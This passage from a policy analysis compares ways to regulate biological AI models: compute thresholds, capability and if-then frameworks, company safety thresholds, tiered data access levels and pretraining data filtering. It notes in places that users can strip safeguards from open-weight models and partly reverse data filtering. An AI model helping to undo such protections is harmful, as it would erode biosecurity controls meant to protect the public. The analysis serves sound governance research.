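Both surveys support the view that voluntary action is rare, but they give less support to a compute threshold as the remedy. Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards, and a threshold of 10^23 would mostly cover large, prominent models. The many small models with no documented precautions would fall below it. This is presumably why the Johns Hopkins submission paired its compute threshold with two triggers that do not depend on size.

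### A number with no published basis

One objection to the lower threshold is that nobody has publicly explained why it was set at 10^23, a thousand times lower than the general one. Neither CSET's commentary on the order nor Epoch AI's study includes a derivation.

The Johns Hopkins submission describes 10^23 as "the current frontier", so the threshold may have been meant to pick out the largest biological models of the day. This explanation fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's finding that, in early 2024, one biological model was above the threshold and more than a dozen were within a factor of ten of it. It doesn't explain the factor of 1,000 as well. Epoch AI noted that leading laboratories regularly trained other models with ten or a hundred times more compute than protein models. A biological threshold based on that gap would have been 10^24 or 10^25.

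Another objection is that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a typical model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute would have a successor above the threshold in little more than a year, and a rule written for a handful of projects would soon cover dozens. But growth may have been slower recently. Villalobos and Atanasov found that most of the increase came between 2017 and 2021, with a relative slowdown afterward.

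Supporters reply that a rough threshold is good enough to start with, because regulators can revise it. The Johns Hopkins submission recommends revisiting its figure regularly, and Bloomfield and colleagues would give regulators "sufficient, although not unlimited, flexibility" to change which models a rule covers. For a reporting duty, this reply largely answers the first objection. If the threshold is ten times too low, some laboratories file unnecessary reports. The same mistake in a rule that delayed or blocked releases would delay useful research, so such a rule would need a better-founded threshold.

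The reply works less well against the second objection, because regulators cannot sensibly revise a threshold without knowing its purpose. The Johns Hopkins submission gives two reasons why 10^23 will need to change. The largest models will keep growing, so a threshold meant to pick them out should rise. But better algorithms and chips may reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a threshold meant to mark danger should fall. Suppose that the largest training runs grow tenfold over three years while the compute needed for a given capability halves each year. The first threshold should then rise to 10^24, and the second should fall to about 1.25 × 10^22, which is 80 times lower.

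A regulator with the power to revise a threshold may also fail to use it well. The 2023 order gave the Commerce Department this power, and Commerce then left biological models to a separate survey. A lower threshold is still defensible as a trigger for reporting if the rule states whether the threshold tracks size or danger and lets a regulator adjust the number without new legislation. The order allowed such adjustments but did not state what its threshold tracked.

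## The case for one capability standard for all models

Supporters of a single capability standard argue that if two models give a user the same dangerous help, their developers should have the same duties, whether the models learned from textbooks or from protein sequences. A capability threshold is defined by a specific danger, whereas nobody explained which danger the 2023 order's biological threshold was meant to address. Under a capability standard, regulators would not have to decide when a dataset is "primarily" biological, and a developer could not avoid the rule by adding text to the training data or by finding a way to train with less compute. A very large model with no dangerous abilities would face no extra duties.

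The Frontier Model Forum treats capability thresholds as a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, which would set the highest acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Regulators ultimately care about risk, but risk estimates are too uncertain to apply reliably. Capability is easier to measure, but someone still has to test the model, and many scientific models come from university groups that have no duty to test them.

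### Threat models before thresholds

In September 2025, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US research organisation, published a detailed version of this argument for biological models, *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*. In it, Rivera (2025) argues that training compute is "significantly removed from risk" because a FLOP count does not measure what a model can do. Larger language models have generally been more capable, but Rivera doubts that the same is true of biological design tools. One model that designs new proteins took about 2 × 10^20 operations to train, less than a four-hundredth of the order's biological threshold, while a model that only predicts structures exceeded the threshold.

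Rivera proposes that officials start with threat models, which describe who might cause harm and how an AI model would help them. Officials and scientists would use these to work out which capabilities are of concern, then how much of each should trigger extra duties, and then how to test for it. The thresholds would go into regulation only after that. Rivera wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to organise this work with outside experts and repeat it as the field changes.

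Each of these steps depends on the one before. Without a threat model, a developer does not know which abilities to test, and a good test score may mean little. For example, biologists already check how closely a model's ranking of designs matches laboratory results, but Rivera found such measures hard to translate into a level of risk. Threat models are fairly well established for language models, but for biological tools Rivera found few tests and little shared understanding of the threats.

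The white paper therefore recommends a standard that did not yet exist, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants a rule soon. A government can apply a compute threshold as soon as it publishes one, whereas the work Rivera proposes could take years. Rivera's criticism of compute thresholds is convincing, but it does not show that a government should drop them before the replacement is ready.

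Some protein designers reject the idea that a design model can have a dangerous capability. At a workshop in January 2025, several argued that a computer-generated design is not a hazard until somebody makes it, and that finding a design that works takes extensive laboratory screening. Rivera accepts that this is true of current tools but expects future ones to produce more reliable designs that need less screening. Identifying a threat at the design stage is also better than waiting for a physical one. Any test has to come before release, because nobody can control a model after its weights are public.

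### RAND's if-then framework

A capability threshold is less useful if officials wait until a model crosses it to discuss what to do. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. "If-then" frameworks are one way to provide them. Officials decide in advance how they will respond if a model gains a certain capability.

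Specialists supported the idea well before anyone worked it out for biological tools. At a February 2025 workshop in Paris held by RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, biosecurity experts and AI developers recommended if-then thresholds based on measurable indicators. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants liked this approach partly because it allows timely action even when nobody can fully quantify the risk. Participants also wanted developers and governments to test both general and specialised tools.

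In December 2026, RAND published a framework of this kind for biological AI models. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee et al. (2026) write that no existing mechanism links safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that governments are not equipped to respond in near real time when a hazardous capability appears. The framework pairs each hazardous capability with a risk threshold and a policy response. It also recommends steps that policymakers can take before any model crosses the threshold.

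Suppose officials are worried about models becoming much more reliable at some difficult design task. To prepare, they would first agree on the level of reliability that calls for action and choose the agency that would act. They might then pay for a test and draft a rule requiring developers to restrict access. When a model passed the agreed level, the agency could issue the rule within weeks. Without this preparation, the agency would first have to ask scientists whether the result was alarming, and the weights might be public before it could act.

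, with separate responses for separate capabilities, a model that crossed one threshold would also not automatically face every safeguard designed for the others, and someone other than the model's developer could be responsible for the response. For instance, if models became better at designing proteins unlike any known ones, the sensible response might be to improve synthesis screening, which Rivera says relies on similarity to known sequences.

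RAND's framework and Rivera's capabilities of concern cover only biological tools. Both support the principle that capability should trigger duties, but neither offers a single list of capabilities for every kind of model. The National Academies' if-then strategy differs from both because it also involves monitoring what training data become available. A shared principle with separate lists is easier to defend than identical thresholds, but regulators would still have to sort models by type to decide which tests apply.

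### How Anthropic and OpenAI word their thresholds

AI companies' safety policies come closest to having identical thresholds. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons do not mention training data, so in principle they could apply to a protein model as well as a chatbot. The table paraphrases Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compared that month.

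| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in producing and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Ability to replace the scarce expertise that holds back the development of novel catastrophic weapons |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carrying out the full engineering process without human intervention |
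| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | None published |

According to the comparison, the companies agree on the lower threshold only in wording. They differ more on the threshold for help to experts, which matters most for specialised biological models. Google DeepMind has no such threshold, and OpenAI had not shown in its published evaluations how it would apply its own.

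The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI's lower threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's upper threshold uses a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023 as its baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the case for a fixed year is that each new model may seem to add little against a moving baseline, even as the total danger grows. A law for all models would have to choose one baseline, and a year that suits chatbots may not suit protein models, which have developed on a different schedule.

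Even a company's own staff can find its thresholds hard to apply. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.7 did not cross the upper threshold, which then concerned "significant help" to expert-backed teams. In the same document, Anthropic admitted that the model met this threshold on a literal reading. It said it would probably change the wording, and it was not confident about how to apply the lower threshold either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that Anthropic does not appear to take the wording literally.

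Anthropic (2026) revised the upper threshold on May 26, two months before the comparison appeared, so that it would "better track the threat model of concern". By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had replaced the test of whether a model gives significant help with a test of whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The new test is more precise, and Anthropic adopted it faster than most legislatures could have amended a statute. But Anthropic also interpreted its own threshold, decided that its own model had not crossed it, and then rewrote it. Although the new wording may well be better, a regulator could not allow every developer to interpret, apply and rewrite its own legal duty.

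Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A government that copied these thresholds into law would struggle to prove that a developer had broken them.

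Anthropic's new wording also fits language models better than scientific ones. A chatbot that can advise on every stage of a project might replace a specialist. A protein model might propose designs that no specialist could produce, but be no help with anything else. One could argue that such a model meets the threshold if the team needed a specialist only for design, or that it does not because the threshold refers to the work as a whole. Anthropic did not need to settle this question for its own models, but anyone writing a rule for all models would.

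The same problem affects the duties that a threshold triggers. Once a model crosses the lower threshold, Anthropic promises safeguards such as automated filters on users' exchanges with the model, exemptions for trusted users and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. Most of these depend on the company running the model on its own servers. A university group that publishes its model's weights cannot filter what users do, and Rivera thinks most academic groups cannot afford to host a model. A capability standard that covers such groups has to give them a practical way to comply. Rivera suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories could host high-risk models and manage access to them.

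### Measuring harm on a common scale

One way around disputes over wording would be to translate every threshold into the harm it permits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attempts this with a simple formula:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The method calculates the harm AI adds by subtracting expected harm per year without AI from expected harm per year with it. It then multiplies the added harm by a factor for how the model is released. The factor is 1 for access through a public online service and less than 1 for restricted access. It may be more than 1 for open weights, because users can modify the model and remove its safeguards. With hypothetical factors of 0.2 for restricted access and 2 for open weights, an open model would add ten times as much expected harm as an equally capable restricted one.

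This is a problem for the simplest version of the position, in which equal capability means equal duties. Two equally capable models may need different safeguards if one developer keeps control of its model and the other does not. Supporters can accept this without giving up the main principle, since a capability threshold could still determine which models need attention, with their developers' duties then depending on the release plan.

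However, a common numerical standard for biology is not yet possible. The comparison produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks, with large uncertainties, but the evidence on biological risk was too thin to justify any minimum standard. For now, regulators would have to rely on thresholds described in words and on expert judgement.

### Who would have to test

An untested model cannot set off a capability trigger, however dangerous it is. The large AI companies have published thresholds and employ people to test against them, but these policies bind only the companies that wrote them. The laws now in force mostly do not cover specialised scientific models. Epoch AI found reported risk evaluations for only about nine specialised biological models. A rule with duties for dangerous models but no duty to test could discourage testing, because a group that never looked for a dangerous capability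 would have nothing to report.

Requiring every scientific developer to test its models would close the gap but place a heavy burden on developers. Halstead judged that most biological tools pose limited risks, so most of the tests would find nothing serious. Many research groups also lack the biosecurity knowledge to run them. According to Rivera, even experts would struggle to write one set of tests for all biological tools, because the tools' inputs and outputs vary so much.

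Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide a risk analysis, and that they try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. For language models, this is a reasonable way to concentrate on the companies with the most capable systems. In biology, it could exempt the wrong developers, since small academic groups develop many of the specialised tools. Exemptions would have to depend on what a group's model might do rather than how many people the group employs.

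Rivera proposes different review processes for companies and universities. The Commerce Department could require private developers of potentially dangerous models to report them and submit them to CAISI for testing before release. For federally funded projects, the White House's science office could make review a condition of the grant. An institution would assess the risks and benefits before receiving the money and prepare a plan to reduce the risks, including through cybersecurity. The finished model would be tested before release.

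Grant conditions suit universities well. The funder already knows who is building the model and can intervene before training begins, when the developers have not yet promised anyone the weights. But the funder would have to judge the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist, and a project could turn out differently from its proposal. The conditions also would not cover privately funded or foreign projects, such as xTrimoPGLM-100B.

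The US government's 2024 policy on high-risk research offered only voluntary guidance on computational models, and the July 2026 policy generally does not prohibit purely computational work. Rivera's proposal has therefore probably not become a general requirement.

### A cheap screen before the full test

Supporters of a capability standard can reply that a cheap first screen would decide who has to test. The screen would only have to rule out the many models that could not be dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggested compute for this purpose, but a compute screen would miss small specialised models.

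Developers' own claims about what a model can do could also trigger scrutiny. They were one of the triggers in the submission from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the scrutiny could be a review of the model's risks on paper or a test before release. Researchers usually want to publicise what their models can do, so an official could often find the claim in a paper's abstract. But if claims had legal consequences, some researchers would have a reason to describe their results more modestly. Others might not realise that a capability was dangerous.

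A questionnaire at the design stage would depend less on publicity. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the chipmaker NVIDIA uses for its own AI models. It rates a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy from 1 to 5, and the highest rating becomes the model's score. Text generation rates 2, molecule discovery rates 3, and a model with many undefined capabilities rates 5. A molecule-discovery model for healthcare that cannot act on its own would therefore score 3. Its engineers would document test results and safeguards, but a detailed risk assessment becomes mandatory only at a score of 4.

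Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple method has reliability problems, but consider it a better guide to risk than compute. NVIDIA designed it for many kinds of risk, and it is too coarse for biosecurity on its own because it gives every molecule-discovery model the same capability rating, harmless or not. A biosecurity version would need more specific questions. Still, the method shows that a developer can complete a capability-based screen before training, without running any tests. It also treats molecule discovery as riskier than text generation from the start, so a model's type affects the screening even where capability is the official criterion.

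Outside experts could do the screening instead. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index that RAND developed with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank. Its assessors rated 13 of 57 biological tools as high concern. If the same proportion held among the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, about 270 would need a full test. The true number should be much lower, because the index concentrated on advanced tools. Even a few dozen would be a lot for testers who still lack agreed methods, but a government programme with its own budget could manage that many.

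Outside screening does not rely on developers to recognise or admit a danger. However, outsiders can usually examine a tool only after its developers have published it, which is too late to prevent the release of a model with open weights. A funder's review or a design-stage questionnaire would come early enough, and outside experts could check a sample of the answers. Regulators should probably set such a screen to flag too many models rather than too few, because a false alarm creates some paperwork and perhaps an unnecessary test for a laboratory, while a dangerous model that passes the screen may be permanently online before anyone tests it.

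## The case for triggers tied to hazardous data

Officials could also screen models for hazardous training data. The 2023 US order counted all biological sequences equally, so developers would have had to report a large model trained only on crop genomes but not a small one trained on the most sensitive pathogen data. Supporters of data-based triggers conclude that biological data is too broad a category, because they think most of it is harmless and a narrow part accounts for most of the concern. A rule tied to that part would cover the small model and exempt the crop model.

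Someone first has to decide what belongs in that narrow part. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so those who leave viral data out of training are making "their best guess". Two developers with the same intentions could therefore exclude quite different data.

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed attempt to replace this guesswork is *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February. It proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out how the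 system would work.

A dataset's level depends on how much it would probably add to a model's dangerous capabilities if a developer trained on it. The BDL scale is unrelated to the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, despite the similar name. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. From BDL-1 upward, each level generally keeps the controls of the one below and adds more.

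| Level | Condition of access | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Records of who used the data, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Accredited identity | Hardware security keys, hidden marks that help to trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Approval of the intended use | Work inside a secure research environment |
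| BDL-4 | Pre-screening | Stricter identity checks and fuller records inside that environment |

In a secure research environment, approved users run their code on the data inside the environment instead of downloading the data, and only checked results can leave. OpenSAFELY, which holds health records in England, already works this way. If a developer trained a model on highly hazardous data inside such an environment, the operator would not let the raw weights out. This restriction would be a data-based trigger on the model, because it would apply whatever the model's size.

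The framework mostly acts earlier, though, before AI developers can get the data. It covers only newly created data, which makes it easier to carry out because nobody can recall data that thousands of people have already downloaded. But this also leaves a large gap, since the billions of protein sequences in public databases would stay there, and a developer who trained only on existing public data would have no new duties, however capable the resulting model. A legislature could borrow the five levels and apply them to existing data too, but it would then have to classify far more material than the proposal covers.

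Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. They would not give that job to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is the world's largest funder of basic research and may not be neutral about the work it pays for. The lead scientist on a project would classify its data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An expert committee would then review that classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would handle the most concerning experiments.

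Scientists could appeal rulings to an independent body. This would address a complaint about the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data, which can take months to decide and whose decisions researchers have found hard to challenge. The rules would also apply to privately funded scientists, whom most US policies on risky research do not cover. If Congress moved slowly, the NIH could issue a first version for its own grantees.

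Support for the five levels is less broad than Axios suggested when it reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, those researchers endorsed an earlier appeal for some system of data access control, made after the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. The five levels are a later proposal for what that system should be.

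Cost is another difficulty. Few secure research environments have enough computing power to train large AI models, and the proposal relies on Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could afford. The closest precedents protect patients' privacy. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the *Science* paper draws on one of them, the NIH's All of Us programme, which lets researchers analyse health data inside a controlled workbench. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that this programme may be a poor example for AI training, because researchers cannot take a model they build there out of the workbench. Keeping the model inside is the purpose of the rule at the highest data levels, but at lower levels it would seriously burden ordinary research.

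### Whether anyone can define hazardous data in advance

The National Academies also make the more basic objection that risky data are hard to define. Researchers struggle to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. They therefore cannot identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent a dangerous prediction while still allowing related beneficial ones. For example, a model may use the same knowledge to predict that one virus is harmful and that another virus carrying a vaccine is safe.

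The remaining option is for developers to exclude large amounts of data. The committee considered this impractical because the most competitive models use all the data available. It also thought exclusion was more likely to hinder research than to protect anyone.

The Biosecurity Data Levels partly avoid this objection because they sort whole categories of data rather than relying on finding individual data points, and approved researchers could still train on restricted material. But they rest on a similar judgement about what a model will learn. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes a model's capabilities will closely relate to the information in its data. They also expect scarcer, more specialised data to matter most. Some models already work without such data, and the framework would need revision if models generalised well from plentiful, ordinary data.

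Other experts doubt the premise more strongly. The 2025 review *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports their view that excluding pathogen data might do little to limit concerning capabilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely accessible data.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses that need testing. A government could reasonably use untested categories to decide which models to examine, but they are a weak basis for deciding which to forbid.

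### The National Academies' if-then strategy

Although the committee had doubts about exclusion, it called the availability of high-quality data a leading indicator of new capabilities, because developers have to amass a large dataset before they can train a model on it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on measured structures from a public archive. Anyone who had followed that archive's growth would have had some warning that such a model was becoming possible.

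The National Academies therefore recommended an "if-then" strategy, to be run by the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. If researchers assembled a certain dataset, officials would start to monitor for the capability it might make possible. If a model then showed that capability, officials would watch for a particular harmful output. They would track data and capabilities with agreed measures, and a capability that passed a set threshold would lead to a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risk.

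Officials would also need realistic threat models. The committee wants them to consider how easy a technology is to use, how well it would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need and how much defenders could limit the damage. In early 2025, the committee knew of no dataset that could train a model for the most serious misuse it considered. The strategy exists because such findings go out of date, and this one is now nearly two years old.

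Under this approach, the government does the monitoring and scientists keep their access to data. A false alarm takes up some of officials' time, while a mistaken restriction could delay a laboratory's work. But monitoring protects less than restriction does, because anyone may have copied a worrying public dataset by the time officials notice it. Pannu argues in Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

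Monitoring also works only for datasets officials know about. US rules do not require private organisations to deposit their data in national repositories. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that proprietary or state-controlled datasets leave outsiders unsure what a model can do. Epoch AI found that 46% of the biological models in its survey share their training data, so officials would have to ask the developers of the other 54% what data they used. A legal duty to disclose the use of listed datasets would help, and would be a modest form of data-based trigger.

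Even a complete list of datasets would not reveal every risk. *From capability uplift to capability governance*, an August 2026 article, accepts data availability as an indicator but focuses on what happens when people combine data, models and other components. A dataset that looks unremarkable alone may matter more once a better model can use it.

### What happened when developers left data out

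Some developers have already tested the link between data and capability by excluding data from their own models. The first Evo model was trained on the genomes of bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Evo 2 added genomes from all domains of life. NVIDIA, which helped develop Evo 2, states that the training data for both models exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The exclusion made little difference to the first model, which focused on bacteria, but it left a deliberate gap in Evo 2's otherwise very broad training set.

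The training data for ESM3-open, the openly released version of a protein model, had a similar gap. The model's developers removed viral sequences and material from organisms on a US control list, according to *Protein Set Transformer*.

Excluding viral data from training made models worse at tasks involving viruses, as the developers intended. Evo 2 can predict the effects of genetic changes across much of biology but does poorly on the human viruses missing from its training data. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when researchers prompted it to generate sequences for those viruses. ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while its performance on other proteins changed little.

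Nobody has published results for an otherwise identical Evo 2 trained on the excluded data, so we don't know how much of its weakness on viral proteins comes from the exclusion. Viral proteins may be difficult to model even with that data.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for a different family of models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one version on the full dataset and others on datasets without some or all viral proteins. Every model had the same number of training steps and token budget.

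One test compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. For viral proteins, the largest model's correlation was 0.196 higher than the smallest model's after training on the full dataset, but only 0.071 higher, about 36% as much, after training without viral proteins. For all other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Excluding viral proteins therefore had a larger effect on viral predictions as the models grew, and it did little harm to predictions for other proteins.

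No compute threshold, however low, could distinguish the versions trained with viral data from those trained without it, because both used the same compute. By the usual formula, the largest models also took only 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 3.15 × 10^11, or about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a seventeenth of the 2023 order's biological threshold.

The experiment also bears on the National Academies' claim that only broad exclusion would be possible. In models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest exclusion removed 0.11% of the database entries and the broadest removed 4.8%. Yet the narrowest raised the models' prediction error on viral proteins by more than 60% as much as the broadest did. The increase in error was also largely limited to the groups of viruses that the researchers had removed, which suggests that a narrow category can work for this kind of model.

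The committee's concern about beneficial uses still applies. A model that knows less about a virus is less useful to someone designing a vaccine against it, and the experiment did not separate protective knowledge from harmful knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues measured performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind. They trained only one model for each combination of size and dataset. The effect was also uneven, and in the mutation test they could be confident of a loss for only one family of viruses.

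Later work, including this study, found that once a model's weights are open, others can at least partly reverse the exclusion of hazardous data. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary by the UK's AISI, notes that developers have sometimes cited exclusion to justify releasing weights. Regulators should be cautious about accepting it as grounds for a permanent exemption from other duties. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the relevant data. Their results give some support to data controls, since the models needed data from a group of viruses to become proficient with that group. But such controls can do little where the data are already public.

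### Filtering the text of language models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found a similar pattern in language models, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models across a hundredfold range of scale and found that filtering the training text was effective and inexpensive. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents because it reduced medical ability by the same amount while harming other abilities less. As with the protein models, filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

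A second study, *Deep Ignorance*, came from the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. It filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did worse on sensitive questions but kept their unrelated abilities. The filtering also resisted tampering better than safeguards added after training. These models are small compared with today's leading chatbots, so the results do not establish how well filtering would work on those larger systems.

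Developers can sort training data more easily for protein models than for language models. Entries in a protein database usually carry a label for the organism they came from, so developers can do much of the sorting by looking up labels. Text has no such labels. A passage about a disease may be a news report, a textbook chapter or something more sensitive, and developers need software to judge billions of passages.

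Data-based triggers suit specialised scientific models better than language models. For a protein model, lawmakers can write a clear condition, such as that the developer trained on a dataset at or above a certain level. For language models trained on much of the internet, a trigger based on the presence of hazardous text could cover almost every developer, because no filter catches everything. The rule would need to set a minimum quantity of hazardous text or require developers to filter to a stated standard.

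### Open data in an outbreak

Restricting data conflicts with a strong trend in US policy toward using more scientific data to train AI. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* urges Congress to create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data and to set standards that make such data ready for AI. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets. The National Academies also want agencies to fund public training data for biology.

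Pooling data and protecting a small part of it are compatible in principle. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) argues for a managed access framework partly because US biological data is scattered across systems that do not work together. A shared repository could make most data easier to find and give officials one place to check who requests the protected part.

Outbreaks are a harder case because the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, and scientists often cannot tell in advance which data they will need. In September 2026, an international group including the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics openly released a large collection of AI predictions about viral proteins to help researchers and drug developers prepare for epidemics.

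*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the Biosecurity Data Levels to the start of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Vaccine developers were using early research to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The framework might have restricted much of that research.

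The *Science* paper addresses this objection by recommending expert panels that could make exceptions, such as "lifting restrictions on relevant data during a disease outbreak". The companion paper goes slightly further, recommending that policymakers remove the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak.

This answers the objection for an outbreak that everyone recognises. In January 2020, though, a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and it might not yet have met. Accredited scientists could have kept working in the meantime, since the levels restrict access without ending it. But a pandemic draws in many laboratories that have never studied the pathogen, and they would have been waiting for approval.

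A better rule might leave data on a newly discovered pathogen open unless the Board acts to restrict it. But nobody can recall data left open by mistake, while officials can lift a mistaken restriction as soon as they notice it. In a fast-moving outbreak, however, a correction that takes even a few weeks may come too late to help, so the guaranteed deadlines that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for ordinary classification would have to shrink to days or hours.

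## The case for leaving specialised models out

Compute thresholds, capability standards and data rules all place duties on people who build scientific models or supply their data. Some lawmakers and scientists would place no trigger on narrow scientific models. The European Commission mostly exempts them because they can do too few things to count as general-purpose AI. Many protein designers want the main controls to apply when a design is made into a physical molecule. The two arguments are independent, and the protein designers' argument is more relevant to biological risk.

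### Breadth and severity

The European Commission considers language the most versatile modality because a model that generates it can communicate, store knowledge and reason. One chatbot can draft a contract, fix a program and explain a disease, while a crystal model is useful only for questions about crystals. Image and video generators tend to be narrower, but the Commission includes them because a single model can make images or videos for many purposes.

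The breadth of general-purpose models is a good reason for much of what the AI Act requires. Other companies build these models into their own products, so they need to understand what the models can do. The Act's copyright duties exist because developers often train general-purpose models on vast amounts of text, images and video that may belong to other people. Both reasons are weaker for a protein model that laboratories use directly and that was trained on public records of natural sequences. The uses of a narrow model are also easier to predict. The developer of a rainfall-forecasting model can list almost everything that users might do with it, which nobody can do for a chatbot.

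However, breadth is only a reason to expect many kinds of harm, and a narrow model can still cause one severe harm. Suppose a general model could cause fifty kinds of harm, each with an expected damage of 2 units, and a narrow model could cause only one, with an expected damage of 100. The total risk is the same, but a test of generality would flag only the general model.

The Commission's examples of exempt models include one that plays chess and one that sharpens images. Their narrowness is reassuring because the few things they can do are fairly harmless. A protein model would also be exempt for being narrow, without anyone checking whether its few capabilities are harmless. The Commission may later use benchmarks as well as compute to identify general-purpose models, but a better measure of generality would still miss a dangerous specialised model. Narrowness is a good reason to spare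 a model from rules designed for broad ones, but not to leave it out of a rule about biological weapons.

### Control at the point of manufacture

A protein design model proposes a string of amino acids. A scientist then orders DNA that encodes it, and a laboratory uses the DNA to make and test the protein. In March 2024, a group of protein designers argued in *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* that no design can do harm before somebody produces it, and that DNA manufacture is therefore "a key biosecurity checkpoint". By April 2025, 186 scientists had signed the document, including the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold. Checks at this point work whichever model produced a design, and even if no model did. They also put the work on companies that sell DNA rather than on every laboratory that trains a model.

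The signatories made ten voluntary commitments. They promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders to industry standards, and to help improve that screening. They also promised to evaluate their own software, report concerning research practices, and limit the release of any system with meaningful risks that they could not resolve. The statement therefore supports examining models, but it leaves this to the designers, who may carry out the commitments in whatever way suits them. Few specialised models have a reported risk evaluation, so the practice does not seem to have spread far.

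Designers also doubt that safeguards built for chatbots would suit their tools. Haydon, one of the statement's organisers, told GeekWire that what works for language models won't necessarily apply in chemistry or molecular biology. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues belong to the community around Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develops protein design software. In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)* (2024), they argue that a chatbot can sometimes detect a harmful purpose in the wording of a request, but no one can tell from a string of amino acids why a user entered it. A chatbot can also refuse to answer, whereas a model that withholds some of its structure predictions fails at its scientific task. They add that almost any capability that might worry an evaluator also has medical uses.

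These are good objections to copying chatbot safeguards, but weaker objections to a duty to report a model or check who is using it, since neither duty requires the model to judge a user's purpose.

Another possible problem with the manufacturing argument is that it would exempt chatbots too. A chatbot's advice about biology harms no one until somebody acts on it, yet the large AI companies set biological thresholds for chatbots. Protein designers could answer that a chatbot might help with laboratory work after the DNA has arrived, when it is too late to screen the order, while a design has to pass screening before anyone can use it. That distinction seems fair, but it makes the exemption depend on how many DNA orders the screening covers.

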